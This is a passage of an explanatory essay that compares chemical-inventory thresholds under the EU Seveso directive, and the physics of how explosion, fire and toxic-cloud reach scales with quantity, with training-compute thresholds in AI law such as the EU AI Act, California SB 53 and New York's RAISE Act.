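# Does hazard scale with quantity? Chemical inventories and AI training compute compared

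## What is a quantity threshold supposed to tell a regulator?

A quantity threshold is a legal rule that imposes duties once a set amount is reached. For decades, European law on major industrial accidents has placed sites under special control once they hold a certain number of tonnes of a dangerous substance. Since 2023, lawmakers have also set thresholds for artificial intelligence (AI), based on the amount of computation used to train a model. In both fields, the quantity is a proxy for how much harm the substance or model could do, which cannot be measured directly.

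Safety engineers distinguish between hazard, risk and consequence. A *hazard* is the potential of a substance or system to cause harm, however unlikely that harm is. A full chlorine tank is a hazard even if it never leaks. *Risk* combines the likelihood and severity of harm, so a second tank with the same contents but better valves has the same hazard and a lower risk. The *consequence* is the harm from a particular accident, such as how many people breathe the gas, and at what dose, given the wind that day. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity used in place of the thing a regulator cares about, as voting laws use age in place of judgement. Tonnes and computation are at best proxies for hazard, and neither measures valves and other safeguards or the competence of the people in charge.

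### Why count something instead of measuring the danger

Measuring the danger directly is slow and imperfect. At a chemical site, an engineer lists the ways a tank could fail, models the cloud from each failure in a range of weather conditions, and counts the people downwind. With an AI model, testers probe for abilities such as writing working cyberattacks. They cannot start until some version of the model exists, and if it does poorly, they may just not have found the right way to prompt it. Regulators cannot do this for every warehouse and every model, so they need a quicker way to choose which ones to examine.

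*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes the fullest case that computation suits this job. Computation is simple to calculate, and a developer can estimate it before training begins. An outside party, such as the company that rents out the chips, can check it without seeing trade secrets. It also rises with cost, so a threshold can exempt small developers. Most of this is true of tonnes as well. A tank's capacity is on the drawings before anyone fills it, and an inspector can compare the gauge with the delivery notes.

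Evasion is less of a problem than one might expect. An operator who avoids a ten-tonne threshold by keeping nine tonnes does have less chlorine on site, although more frequent tanker deliveries move some of the danger onto the road. Heim and Koessler argue similarly that a developer who trains with less computation will, for a given method, get a less capable model. That qualification is important because better methods can produce an equally capable model with less computation.

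The same paper calls training computation a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for the risk of large-scale harm, but defends it as a first filter. It concedes that better proxies exist, including formal risk estimates and tests of what a model can do. These are harder to obtain and are mostly available too late to help decide which models need testing.

### Screens and limits

That defence depends on what the threshold is for. Some thresholds are limits. A driver over the legal blood-alcohol level has committed an offence even if he was driving well. Other thresholds are screens, which only prompt a closer look, as when an unusual result on a routine blood test leads to more tests.

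The difference between a limit and a screen matters because a *false positive*, a harmless case that the threshold catches, does more harm under a limit. A limit forbids the harmless activity, while a screen only requires someone to fill in forms and undergo an examination that finds nothing. A *false negative*, a hazardous case that the threshold misses, is no less serious under a screen than under a limit. A screen can therefore use a fairly crude proxy, provided that the regulator sets the threshold low enough to err towards catching too much and has the staff to examine the cases caught.

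The chemical and AI regimes both use thresholds mainly as screens. A company may lawfully keep 500 tonnes of chlorine. The authorities can stop it if its precautions are seriously deficient, but they base that judgement on the precautions, not the tonnage. A developer may likewise train and sell a model above the current AI thresholds. However, crossing a threshold also immediately triggers some protective duties, such as securing the model against theft. Heim and Koessler accept such precautions if the regulator can lift them when they prove unnecessary.

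### Tonnes: the Seveso tiers

The European chemical regime takes its name from Seveso, an Italian town where a plant released a cloud containing dioxin in 1976. The current law is the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012). Its first annex lists hazard categories, such as acutely toxic substances or flammable gases, and separately lists 48 named substances or groups of substances. Most entries have two threshold quantities, called "qualifying quantities" in the directive, one for a lower tier of duties and one for an upper tier.

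The thresholds for chlorine are 10 and 25 tonnes. Its toxicity classification alone would put it in a category with thresholds of 50 and 200 tonnes, but an entry that lists a substance by name overrides the category. Lawmakers therefore treated chlorine as deserving attention at a fifth of the amount its category would suggest.

An operator with 10 tonnes must notify the authorities and write a major-accident prevention policy, which sets out how the company plans to control the hazard. At 25 tonnes the operator must also draw up an internal emergency plan and produce a safety report showing that it has identified the possible major accidents and taken the measures needed to prevent them. Upper-tier sites must also give the public more information, and inspectors visit them more often.

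The counting rules close some obvious gaps. What matters is the *inventory*, the mass of the substance at the site, and the directive takes the largest amount present or likely to be present at any one time. A half-empty tank on inspection day is no defence. Nor can an operator stay out by holding a little less than the threshold of several substances. If no single substance reaches its threshold, the operator divides each quantity by the threshold for that substance and adds up the fractions:

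q₁/Q₁ + q₂/Q₂ + q₃/Q₃ + … ≥ 1

For example, a site might hold 6 tonnes of chlorine and 25 tonnes of anhydrous ammonia, whose lower-tier thresholds are 10 and 50 tonnes. Dividing each quantity by its threshold and adding the results gives 6/10 + 25/50 = 1.1. This is above 1, so the site is in the lower tier. With the upper-tier thresholds of 25 and 200 tonnes, the sum is about 0.37, so the site is not in the upper tier. Operators calculate separate sums for health, physical and environmental hazards, so they don't count a poison and an explosive towards the same total.

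The thresholds vary enormously between substances. Phosgene, a gas used as a weapon in the First World War, has a lower-tier threshold of 0.3 tonnes, while the figure for heavy fuel oil is 2,500 tonnes. For the most toxic dioxins, the annex gives one kilogram. Thresholds can differ even for a single compound. Ammonium nitrate has four entries, with thresholds starting at 10 tonnes for reject material and at 5,000 tonnes for certain blended fertilisers. The list therefore already incorporates a good deal of knowledge about hazard, and a regulator can learn very little from a quantity in tonnes without knowing what the material is.

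### FLOP: how training compute is counted

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts step by step as the model processes data. Each step is simple arithmetic on numbers stored in a format called floating point. One addition or multiplication is one floating-point operation, or FLOP. *Training compute* is the total number of these operations during training.

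Training compute is a total number of operations, while chip makers advertise operations per second, often with nearly the same abbreviation. The two differ in the same way as kilometres and kilometres per hour, but *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, an article in the German trade press, complains that even official documents confuse them.

One of the two usual ways to calculate the total starts from the hardware. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip that can perform 312 trillion operations per second. Running at that speed for a week, it completes about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. Reaching 10^25 FLOP would take roughly 53,000 such chips for a week, or 1,000 for a year. Real training runs need more, because chips spend much of their time idle until data arrives or other chips finish their work.

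The other way starts from the model. For the common type of language model, a good approximation is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where a token is a word or a fragment of one in the training data. The six comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how the parameters should change. Meta's Llama 3 405B has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The Austrian regulator RTR arrived at the same figure, according to *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*.

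The arithmetic is easy, but Heim and Koessler note that there is no standard method for deciding what to include in the total. The main dispute concerns *post-training*, the further training a model receives after its main run on general data. A recital (an explanatory passage) of the EU's AI Act points to a cumulative count that includes fine-tuning and even synthetic data generation. Heim and Koessler would count only the main run. They say that fine-tuning usually adds around 1%, and at most about 14% in the cases they know, and that other companies may fine-tune the same model many times. This argument was reasonable in 2024 but has weakened as developers have come to use far more compute for reinforcement learning after the main run. Chlorine doesn't raise this problem, because it is measured by the mass in the tank.

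### The figures now in law

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set the first legal compute threshold in October 2023. It required companies to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Three statutes now matter most.

| Law | Threshold | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | The provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity |
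| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | The developer must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents; developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework |
| New York, RAISE Act (duties from 2027) | More than 10^26 operations | Developers with revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours |

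The two American laws combine a threshold for the model with a threshold for the company, so a small company that managed to train a very large model would not face the heavier duties.

The EU's AI Act openly treats training compute as a proxy for capability, and capability as a sign of "systemic risk". This is its term for large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models, where "general-purpose" means able to perform a wide range of tasks. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model falls into the systemic-risk class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Commission can establish with benchmarks and other technical tools. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have them, though its provider may try to rebut the presumption. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.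 Providers of other general-purpose models have lighter duties: technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training content. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, mostly to postpone rules on AI in sensitive uses such as recruitment, but kept the 10^25 threshold. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amends Articles 50 and 56 but nothing in between, so Article 51, which sets the threshold, is unchanged. The Commission can still change the figure by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. A review of the threshold was among its priorities for 2026, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities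 for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one. The copy of Article 51 that artificialintelligenceact.eu stored after the July amendments took effect still has 10^25, and no delegated act changing it has come to light.

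### Ten times more

A regulator who sets a quantity threshold assumes that more of the quantity means more potential harm. One can test this assumption by asking what happens to the potential harm if the quantity rises tenfold, and how sure one can be of the answer.

A quantity threshold's usefulness depends partly on how steeply harm rises with quantity. Suppose that potential harm H grows with quantity Q as H = k × Q^b. If b is 1, ten times the quantity means ten times the harm. If b is one third, it means only a little more than twice the harm, and if b is zero, the regulator is counting the wrong thing. However large b is, two sites or two models with the same Q may differ so widely in H that the threshold sorts them badly. The value of k may also change over time. Chlorine is no more poisonous today than it was when the directive passed in 2012, but training with 10^25 FLOP may produce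 a good deal more capability than it did in 2023.

For chlorine, H can be the greatest distance at which the gas injures people, or the number of people within that distance. There is no agreed unit of harm for AI models. Researchers instead measure capabilities that may lead to harm, such as how well a model predicts text, how it scores on general tests and whether it can break into a computer network.

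## How does the reach of an explosion, fire or toxic cloud grow with quantity?

A convenient measure of potential harm at a chemical site is the *consequence distance*, the farthest distance from an accident at which a chosen level of harm still occurs. French planners use several levels when they decide what may stand near a hazardous site, according to the Danish EPA's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU*. For explosions, one level is where the blast adds 200 millibars to normal air pressure, which they count as a very serious danger to life, and another is at 20 millibars, where windows break. They have similar levels for heat and poisonous gas. The same accident therefore has a shorter consequence distance for death than for minor damage. Both distances grow with the mass of the substance, at a rate that depends on whether it explodes, burns or drifts as a cloud.

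### Explosions

When a high explosive detonates, it turns almost instantly into hot gas, which drives the surrounding air outwards as a shock wave. *Overpressure* is how far the pressure in this wave exceeds normal air pressure. An overpressure of 3 pounds per square inch (psi) is about a fifth of normal air pressure and almost exactly the French figure of 200 millibars. It pushes on ten square metres of wall with the weight of about 20 tonnes. According to the Government of Canada's *Rationale for list of regulated substances under Canadian Environmental Protection Act*, which explains methods taken from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), such a wave can seriously damage buildings, throw people to the ground, wound them with flying glass and perhaps rupture their eardrums.

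The distance at which a given overpressure occurs follows from how the energy spreads out. Suppose that an explosive releases energy E. By the time the shock wave has travelled a distance D, this energy has spread through a volume proportional to D³, so each cubic metre holds an amount proportional to E/D³. Pressure is itself energy per unit of volume. The overpressure at D therefore depends only on E/D³ and on the pressure of the surrounding air, which is much the same everywhere. Two explosions of different sizes produce equal overpressures at the distances where E/D³ is equal. Energy is proportional to the mass of explosive, W, so W/D³ is equal there too, and taking the cube root gives

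D = K × W^(1/3)

K is a constant for each level of overpressure, and engineers derive it from the observed effects of explosions. It is small for 3 psi, which occurs only near the explosion, and larger for lower overpressures.

Engineers apply the formula to other substances using *TNT equivalence*, the mass of TNT that would produce the same overpressure at the same distance. The *Guideline for Quantitative Risk Assessment*, a Dutch manual often called the Purple Book, gives the explosion energy of TNT as 4,600 kilojoules per kilogram. An explosive with half that energy per kilogram is treated as half its mass of TNT. Fuel gases are harder to convert. A kilogram of propane releases about ten times as much energy when it burns as a kilogram of TNT does when it explodes, but in an accident most of the propane burns too slowly to add to the blast. Analysts commonly assume that 1% to 10% of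 the energy goes into the shock wave, and the percentage they choose is largely a matter of judgement.

The distance at which an explosion produces a given pressure grows with the cube root of the explosive's mass, so doubling the distance takes eight times the mass. The EPA calculated that about 5,000 lb (2.27 tonnes) of high explosive would produce 3 psi at 100 metres. The cube root of 5,000 is 17.1 and 100 metres is 328 feet, so K, the distance divided by the cube root of the mass, is about 19 in feet and pounds. With ten times as much explosive, the distance grows to about 215 metres, and the area within it increases about 4.6 times, from 3.1 hectares to 14.6.

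Environment Canada's *Rationale for the Development of a List of Regulated Substances Under CEPA* (2002) gives distances in metres for a range of masses and overpressures:

| Mass of explosive | 3 psi | 1 psi | 0.4 psi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 lb (23 kg) | 22 | 48 | 97 |
| 1,000 lb (450 kg) | 61 | 131 | 251 |
| 5,000 lb (2,270 kg) | 104 | 224 | 431 |

The distance an explosion reaches depends heavily on the chosen level of harm. For 5,000 lb of explosive, the blast pressure falls to 3 psi at 104 metres and to 0.4 psi at 431 metres. Producing 3 psi at 431 metres would take about 70 times as much explosive. These figures are calculated from the scaling law, so they cannot test it.

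In the formula H = k × Q^b, b is one third if harm means distance and two thirds if it means area, so harm rises less than in proportion to mass. If people live evenly spread around the site, the number in danger is proportional to the area. Ten separate stores of 2.27 tonnes, far enough apart not to set each other off, therefore endanger about twice as many people as one store of 22.7 tonnes.

Neighbours are rarely so evenly spread, though. If the nearest street is 150 metres away, 2.27 tonnes of explosive cannot produce 3 psi there, but ten times as much can. Casualties at a particular site can therefore jump suddenly as the quantity increases, even though the reach of the blast grows smoothly.

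### Fires and vapour clouds

A tank of liquefied gas, such as propane, can burst when a fire heats it from outside. In *Flixborough Versus Seveso*, a comparison of chemical hazards written about four years after the Seveso accident, Wilson describes how the liquid boils and the pressure rises even though the tank is already venting gas. When the steel gives way, the contents escape all at once and burn in the air as a fireball. Engineers call this a boiling liquid expanding vapour explosion, or BLEVE, but Wilson notes that the blast is usually fairly minor and the fireball does more damage.

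Engineers commonly estimate the size and duration of the fireball with the formulas

diameter ≈ 5.8 × M^(1/3)

duration ≈ 0.45 × M^(1/3)

where M is the mass of fuel in kilograms, the diameter is in metres and the duration is in seconds. Above about 30 tonnes, the duration grows more slowly than this. The cube root appears again because each kilogram of fuel needs a certain volume of air to burn, so the volume of the fireball is proportional to the mass. Five tonnes of propane make a fireball about 100 metres across that lasts 8 seconds. Fifty tonnes make one about 214 metres across that lasts 16.

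People can be burned beyond the flames, and the distance at which this happens grows faster than the cube root of the fuel mass M because a bigger fireball also lasts longer. One of the French criteria for burns uses a dose equal to the heat intensity to the power 4/3, multiplied by the exposure time. Well outside the fireball, the intensity at a distance r is proportional to M^(2/3)/r², so the dose over the fireball's duration is proportional to M^(11/9)/r^(8/3). For a fixed dose, r then grows roughly as M^0.46, so ten times the fuel causes the same burns 2.9 times as far away. Moisture in the air absorbs some of the heat, which makes the true figure a little smaller.

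Wilson asked how much liquefied gas would endanger one square kilometre, if people were safe at two fireball diameters from the edge of the flames. Data from the 1960s gave 200 tonnes, while the formula above gives about 59 tonnes. The fireball widths from the two methods differ by a factor of only 1.5, but mass scales with the cube of distance, so the tonnages differ by a factor of 3.4. This matters when working back from a distance to a tonnage, as regulators have sometimes done to set thresholds.

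Other fire hazards depend less on mass. Fragments of a burst tank can fly for hundreds of metres, and Wilson cites a study of 84 explosions that recommended a safe radius of 600 metres around any burning tank car of liquefied flammable gas. With a pool of burning liquid, the heat at a distance depends mainly on the pool's surface area, and extra depth makes it burn longer. Wilson calculated that a pool about 90 metres across would be a major hazard. A pool that wide contains 5,000 tonnes at a depth of one metre and 500 tonnes at ten centimetres.

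Escaping gas may also drift and mix with air before it ignites. Most such clouds burn without much of a blast. In still, open air, a flame moves through the mixture at a few metres per second, and the hot gas has room to expand, so the pressure hardly rises. If there are obstacles such as pipework, the expanding gas pushes unburnt gas past them and makes it turbulent. Turbulent gas burns faster, which pushes the gas ahead of the flame even harder. If this continues for long enough, the flame drives a damaging pressure wave. In a large cloud, the flame has further to travel and is more likely to meet obstacles.

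This probably explains why small clouds have rarely exploded in the open. Wilson used accident records to put the lower limit at about 5 tonnes of vapour for ordinary hydrocarbons, and perhaps 1 tonne for hydrogen, acetylene or ethylene oxide. The gas also had to escape at around a tonne per minute or more, usually for more than 30 seconds before it ignited. The EPA similarly concluded from historical data that explosions were unlikely below 10,000 lb (4.5 tonnes). For most hydrocarbons kept liquid under pressure, 6 to 20 tonnes must be released to create a 5-tonne cloud.

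These limits describe past accidents and are not laws of physics. Much smaller amounts of gas can explode inside a building, though Wilson notes that these explosions generally don't harm the public outside the site. For clouds in the open, harm hardly follows a power law. A cloud of less than a few tonnes usually burns with little blast, while a 5-tonne cloud that explodes can cause damage over more than a square kilometre.

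The Buncefield explosion showed that the mass of a vapour cloud can matter less than what the cloud surrounds. On 11 December 2005, a tank at this oil depot north of London overflowed while being filled because its gauge had stuck and a safety switch failed to stop the flow. More than 250,000 litres of petrol, nearly 200 tonnes, poured down the side. The falling petrol broke into droplets, and a low cloud of vapour and mist spread over the depot and the car parks of nearby offices. The cloud exploded at about six that Sunday morning, injuring more than 40 people but killing nobody.

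The official inquiry, the Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board, estimated from the damage that overpressures in the car parks had reached 700 to 1,000 millibars. A standard method would have predicted 20 to 50 millibars for such open ground. Specialists working for the inquiry concluded that dense trees and undergrowth along the lanes beside the depot had probably accelerated the flame. Without the vegetation, the same cloud might have burned with little blast.

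Wilson had set the major-hazard quantity for highly flammable liquids such as petrol at 5,000 tonnes, assuming that the danger came from a burning pool. At Buncefield, less than a twentieth of that amount escaped and caused a major explosion. A calculation can therefore be badly wrong if it assumes the wrong kind of accident. Buncefield does not contradict the 5-tonne limit, since the spill was far larger than that.

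### Toxic clouds

For a poisonous gas, the calculation starts with the *source term*, which is how much material escapes, how fast and in what physical state. Chlorine boils at −34 °C, so at ordinary temperatures it stays liquid only under pressure. If a hole opens below the liquid level, the liquid jets out and immediately starts to boil. Boiling uses up heat from the liquid itself, and the violent phase ends once the remaining liquid has cooled to −34 °C. The fraction that turns to gas at once is therefore

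flash fraction ≈ c × (T − T_b) / L

where c is the heat needed to warm a kilogram of the liquid by one degree, T is the storage temperature, T_b is the boiling point and L is the heat needed to vaporise a kilogram. For chlorine stored at 20 °C, this gives about 18%.

The US Department of Homeland Security led a set of large field trials called Jack Rabbit II at an army test site in the Utah desert in 2015 and 2016 (Fox, Hanna and colleagues, 2021, *Overview of the Jack Rabbit II (JR II) Field Experiments*). In nine trials, the teams released between 5 and 20 tons of chlorine at a time. Hanna, Chang and Mazzola (2017), in *Analysis of Variations of Concentrations with Downwind Distance*, estimate that about 20% of the chlorine left the tank as gas. The rest left as droplets less than a tenth of a millimetre across, small enough to drift with the gas.

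The position of the hole greatly affected how much chlorine escaped and how fast. In one trial, 8.4 tonnes escaped through a 15-centimetre hole in the bottom of a tank in 33 seconds, an average of 253 kilograms per second. In another, the hole was at the top of a tank that held 9.1 tonnes. The main jet carried away only 2.4 tonnes, about a quarter of the contents, at an average of 79 kilograms per second, and most of the rest stayed in the tank as liquid.

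A tank that breaks apart releases everything at once. Wilson estimated that 2 tonnes of chlorine in a tank that breaks apart are as dangerous as 10 tonnes in a tank punctured above the liquid level. Refrigeration reduces the danger, because liquid already at its boiling point does not flash. If a refrigerated tank has a hole above the liquid level, the gas escapes slowly, only as fast as the liquid evaporates.

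Once outside, the gas mixes with air and becomes less concentrated as it travels. Suppose that a leak releases Q kilograms per second into a wind of u metres per second. The gas from each second of the leak occupies a slice of air u metres long. If turbulence has spread the plume to a width w and a height h, the concentration is

C ≈ Q / (u × w × h)

If the width and height both grow in proportion to the distance x, then C is proportional to Q/(u × x²). The distance at which C falls to a given harmful level therefore grows as the square root of Q. A sudden release forms a single puff that also spreads along the wind, so its volume grows as x³ and the distance to a given concentration grows only as the cube root of the mass. Real clouds often spread more slowly than in this simple model, which makes both exponents somewhat larger.

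Injury depends on both the concentration of the gas and how long people breathe it. Toxicologists often express the dose as C^n × t, where C is the concentration, t is the exposure time and n depends on the substance. British practice uses n = 2 for chlorine, so doubling the concentration is as harmful as quadrupling the time. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, bases its reference dose on the exposure that kills about 1% of laboratory animals. Observing a 1% death rate would take at least 100 animals at each exposure, and experimenters typically use groups of 5 or 10, so this figure involves some extrapolation.

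For a puff, t is roughly proportional to the puff's size and therefore to the distance x. With n = 2, the dose is proportional to M²/x⁶ × x = M²/x⁵, so the distance at which the dose reaches a given level grows as M^(2/5).

For a plume, the distance depends on how the tank leaks. If the whole contents always escape in the same time, ten times the mass means ten times the release rate, and the distance grows as the square root of the mass. But the rate through a hole depends on the hole's size and the pressure behind it, and a larger tank need not have a larger hole or higher pressure. It may instead leak for longer, which increases the exposure time but not the concentration downwind. With n = 2, the distance for a fixed dose then grows as M^(1/4), and people have more time to leave or shut their windows.

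The table gives the results for a tenfold increase in mass. The area for plumes is calculated assuming that width grows in proportion to length.

| Accident | Distance grows as | Distance multiplied by | Area multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion, fixed overpressure | M^(1/3) | 2.2 | 4.6 |
| Fireball, fixed heat dose | M^0.46 | 2.9 | 8.3 |
| Toxic puff, fixed dose | M^(2/5) | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| Toxic plume, tank empties in a fixed time | M^(1/2) | 3.2 | 10 |
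| Toxic plume, hole of fixed size | M^(1/4) | 1.8 | 3.2 |

Chlorine doesn't quite fit this account, because the gas is about two and a half times as dense as air, and the cold mixture of gas and droplets that leaves a tank is denser still. For the trial with the hole at the top, Hanna and colleagues calculated that the mixture had a density of about 12.5 kilograms per cubic metre, roughly ten times that of air. The jet rose about 40 metres, sank, reached the ground some 60 metres downwind and spread out in all directions. In earlier trials in 2010, the chlorine filled a hollow 50 metres wide and 2 metres deep.

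A dense cloud is therefore wider and lower than an ordinary plume, and it mixes less with the air above. Wilson reviewed the models available at the time and concluded that the standard theory overestimated how far these clouds travel downwind by 20% to 40%. It also underestimated their sideways spread by a factor of more than two, so the area in danger could be larger than the theory predicted.

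Even so, the measured concentrations follow a simple law. Hanna and colleagues combined the nine Jack Rabbit II trials with four from 2010 and two that the British carried out at sea in Lyme Bay in 1927. They took the highest concentration at each distance, from 25 metres to 11 kilometres, and found that it fitted

C × u / Q = 8.5 × x^(−5/3)

The distance x at which the cloud has a given concentration grows as Q^0.6, where Q is the release rate. This is a little faster than the square root. A chlorine release of 250 kilograms per second in a wind of 3 metres per second produces a concentration of about 2,400 parts per million at one kilometre. At a tenth of the release rate, the same concentration occurs at about 250 metres.

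Practical engineering rules have similar exponents. Dow Chemical developed its Chemical Exposure Index to rate the danger of toxic releases to workers and neighbours, according to the publisher's page for AIChE's *Dow's Chemical Exposure Index Guide, 1st Edition* (1998). The index makes the hazard distance proportional to the square root of the rate at which material becomes airborne.

The Dutch guideline uses mass and distance to decide which installations on a site need a full risk analysis. It calculates a hazard score, A, from the mass and storage conditions, then multiplies A by (100/L)² for toxic substances or (100/L)³ for flammable and explosive ones, where L is the distance in metres from the installation. An installation needs analysis if the result exceeds 1 at the nearest homes, or if it exceeds 1 at the site boundary and is more than half the highest result there. The distance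 at which the result falls to 1 therefore grows as the square root of A for toxic substances and as the cube root of A for flammable and explosive ones.

In one of the guideline's examples, a production unit inside a building holds 2,100 kilograms of chlorine, which is 7 times the limit value of 300 kilograms for a gas that toxic. The guideline multiplies this 7 by 10 for the high pressure and by 0.1 for the building, so A is 7. The result falls to 1 at 265 metres. That distance would be 837 metres with ten times the chlorine, or with the original amount outdoors. The factors for the type of installation, its enclosure and the state of the substance can together change the score 10,000-fold for the same mass.

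The Dow and Dutch rules are weaker evidence than the field trials, because both rest on the same theory of dispersion and the Dutch values came out of discussions between industry and government. But like the measurements, they indicate that if a larger store means a proportionally faster release, the area of a toxic plume grows at least in proportion to the mass. An extra tonne of chlorine then adds as much danger at a large store as at a small one, which is not true of explosives.

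### How much the weather matters

The exponents describe what happens when only the quantity changes, but in a real accident the weather, the terrain and the type of failure vary too. The EPA found out how much this variation matters when it considered using a dispersion model to set thresholds for toxic substances. It asked how much of a substance, released over 30 minutes, would produce a dangerous concentration 100 metres away. The dangerous concentration was the highest from which a person could escape within half an hour without lasting harm.

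The agency ran the calculation for a moderate case, with a wind of 4.3 metres per second, neutral air and urban surroundings. It then repeated the calculation for an extreme case, with a wind of 1.5 metres per second, very stable air and open country. The results differed by a factor of about 100. The quantity in the model is proportional to wind speed, which accounts for a factor of 2.9. The remaining factor of about 35 must come from how strongly the air mixes. Stable air, typical of clear, calm nights, has little turbulence, and open country has few buildings to create more.

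If the reach of a toxic cloud grows with the square root of quantity, replacing a 1-tonne tank with a 100-tonne one increases the reach tenfold. Changing the weather and terrain assumed in the model can change the predicted reach just as much.

Models do much better when the conditions are known. Mazzola, Hanna and colleagues compared model predictions with the concentrations measured in Jack Rabbit II (*Results of comparisons of the predictions of 17 dense gas dispersion models*, 2021). As a group, the models performed adequately by the usual standard, which is a prediction within a factor of two. An error of a factor of two in concentration means an error of only a factor of about 1.5 in distance. HSE, which took part with its own model, DRIFT, concluded that DRIFT gave reliable predictions for large chlorine releases.

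But the trials covered a narrow range of conditions. The teams released chlorine only in the morning, when the wind was between 2 and 6 metres per second and blowing towards the instruments. Mazzola and colleagues note that very little chlorine settled on the desert ground. Plants and soil rich in organic matter would remove much more of it, so the same release might not reach as far across farmland.

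Even under these conditions, measurements from the 15 trials that Hanna and colleagues analysed varied considerably. After adjustment for wind speed and release rate, the measurements at any given distance differed from the fitted line by up to a factor of three or four in either direction, which corresponds to about a factor of two in distance. The lowest values generally came from the 2015 trials, in which the chlorine passed through a mock town of about 80 shipping containers. Hanna and colleagues suggest that the containers increased mixing close to the tank.

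Most of a regulator's uncertainty therefore comes from the circumstances of the accident. The experimenters knew where the hole was and had measured the wind, whereas an inspector can know a chlorine tank's capacity but not where it would fail or what the weather would be that day.

### The most that can escape

The inspector can still be sure that the tank will not release more chlorine than it holds, so inventory is an upper bound on the source term, however uncertain the rest of the calculation is. *Offsite Consequence Analysis*, the EPA's guidance for companies, relies on this limit. It defines the worst case as the release of the largest quantity from a single vessel or process line that results in the greatest consequence distance. The company doesn't have to estimate how likely such a release is or how much might stay in the tank.

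A single vessel usually contains less than the whole site. Fifty tonnes of chlorine in ten well-separated tanks have a smaller worst case than fifty tonnes in one tank. Even if a fire or an earthquake breaks every tank, the release cannot exceed the total. The quantity of a flammable substance also limits the energy it can release. Propane burns with oxygen from the surrounding air, but the heat from the fire cannot exceed the mass of propane multiplied by its energy content.

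The ceiling holds only if the list of what is on the site is complete, including temporary stocks. Wilson mentions a 15-tonne road tanker that supplies a 10-tonne chlorine tank. While the tanker is connected, the site may hold up to 25 tonnes of chlorine, two and a half times the capacity of the fixed tank.

Chemical reactions can also produce substances that are not normally present. At Seveso, dioxin was ordinarily a very minor by-product, and a significant amount formed only when an unwanted reaction occurred in the reactor. The Dutch guideline therefore includes substances that a process could generate if it went out of control. Even so, the mass of dioxin produced at Seveso could not have exceeded the mass of chemicals in the reactor.

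## How were the legal thresholds for chemicals chosen, and does the accident record support them?

The scaling laws relate mass to distance, so to set a threshold in tonnes, a regulator must first decide how far the harm may reach and how severe it may be at that distance. Advisers to the British, American and European authorities made these choices in different ways between the late 1970s and the 1990s. Officials then changed many of the resulting thresholds for reasons that had little to do with physics.

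### One square kilometre

Wilson worked at Harwell Laboratory, part of the UK Atomic Energy Authority. Around 1980, Britain was drafting rules on which sites would have to notify the authorities, and he wanted a way to compare substances that do harm in very different ways. He considered using the expected number of deaths, but that would have meant guessing how many people live near a typical site, how quickly they would leave and how much they would panic, so he used an area instead. He set each substance's threshold at the mass that would produce a "damage zone" of one square kilometre, beyond which people are reasonably safe. A circular zone of that size has a radius of 564 metres.

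"Reasonably safe" needs a separate definition for each kind of accident. For a burning pool, Wilson chose a heat intensity that people can tolerate for just under a minute. For toxic gases, he chose twice the concentration that workplace rules allow for occasional 15-minute exposures, because most gases had no emergency limit for the public. Assuming average weather and a tank punctured above the liquid level, he arrived at 10 tonnes for chlorine, or perhaps 2 tonnes if the tank breaks apart.

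For explosions, the threshold also depends on which overpressure defines the edge of the zone. At 20 millibars, the probability of serious damage is below 5%, and it takes about 2 tonnes of TNT, or the equivalent in another explosive, to produce this pressure at the edge. At 50 millibars, buildings suffer some structural damage, and it takes about 8 tonnes. Either definition is reasonable, so the calculation determines the threshold only to within a factor of four.

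The EPA's threshold for high explosives, 2.27 tonnes, is close to Wilson's lower figure, but the two rest on different criteria. The EPA asked what quantity would produce about 200 millibars at 100 metres, which is ten times the pressure Wilson used at less than a fifth of the distance, and these differences happen to cancel out.

In theory, quite small amounts of many unstable substances could damage a square kilometre, but past accidents suggested they explode only in much larger amounts. In those cases Wilson used the larger amount instead of the calculated one. His review of ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser ingredient, found explosions only where there were more than about 250 to 500 tonnes, an impurity such as organic material, and a detonator or outside heat to start the reaction.

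In 2013, a fire at a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, set off roughly 30 tons of ammonium nitrate and killed 15 people. The depot probably held no more than 60 tons in total. The EU's Seveso rules start to apply to fertiliser-grade ammonium nitrate at 1,250 tonnes, so they might not have covered a similar depot in Europe.

Wilson's results generally matched the quantities in the draft British regulations, though some differed by up to a factor of five. But for many volatile liquids, he calculated only their danger relative to chlorine, then converted the results to tonnes by fixing chlorine at 10, which was also the draft British figure. He acknowledged that one square kilometre was an arbitrary choice, and took the match as a sign that officials had something similar in mind. The comparison therefore suggests that officials had been fairly consistent from one substance to the next, but it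 cannot show that either set of figures predicts accidents.

### A ranking of poisons

The EPA took a different approach to toxic substances, which the Government of Canada describes in detail because it adopted the same method. The agency ranked the substances first and attached quantities afterwards. It calculated

ranking factor = C / V

where C is the same 30-minute escape concentration that the agency used in its dispersion model, and V measures how readily the substance gets into the air. A low ranking factor means a more dangerous substance. Gases have a V of 1, since all of a gas could become airborne. For liquids, the agency estimated how fast a pool one centimetre deep would evaporate at its boiling point, and simplified the result to

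V = 1.6 × M^0.67 / (T + 273)

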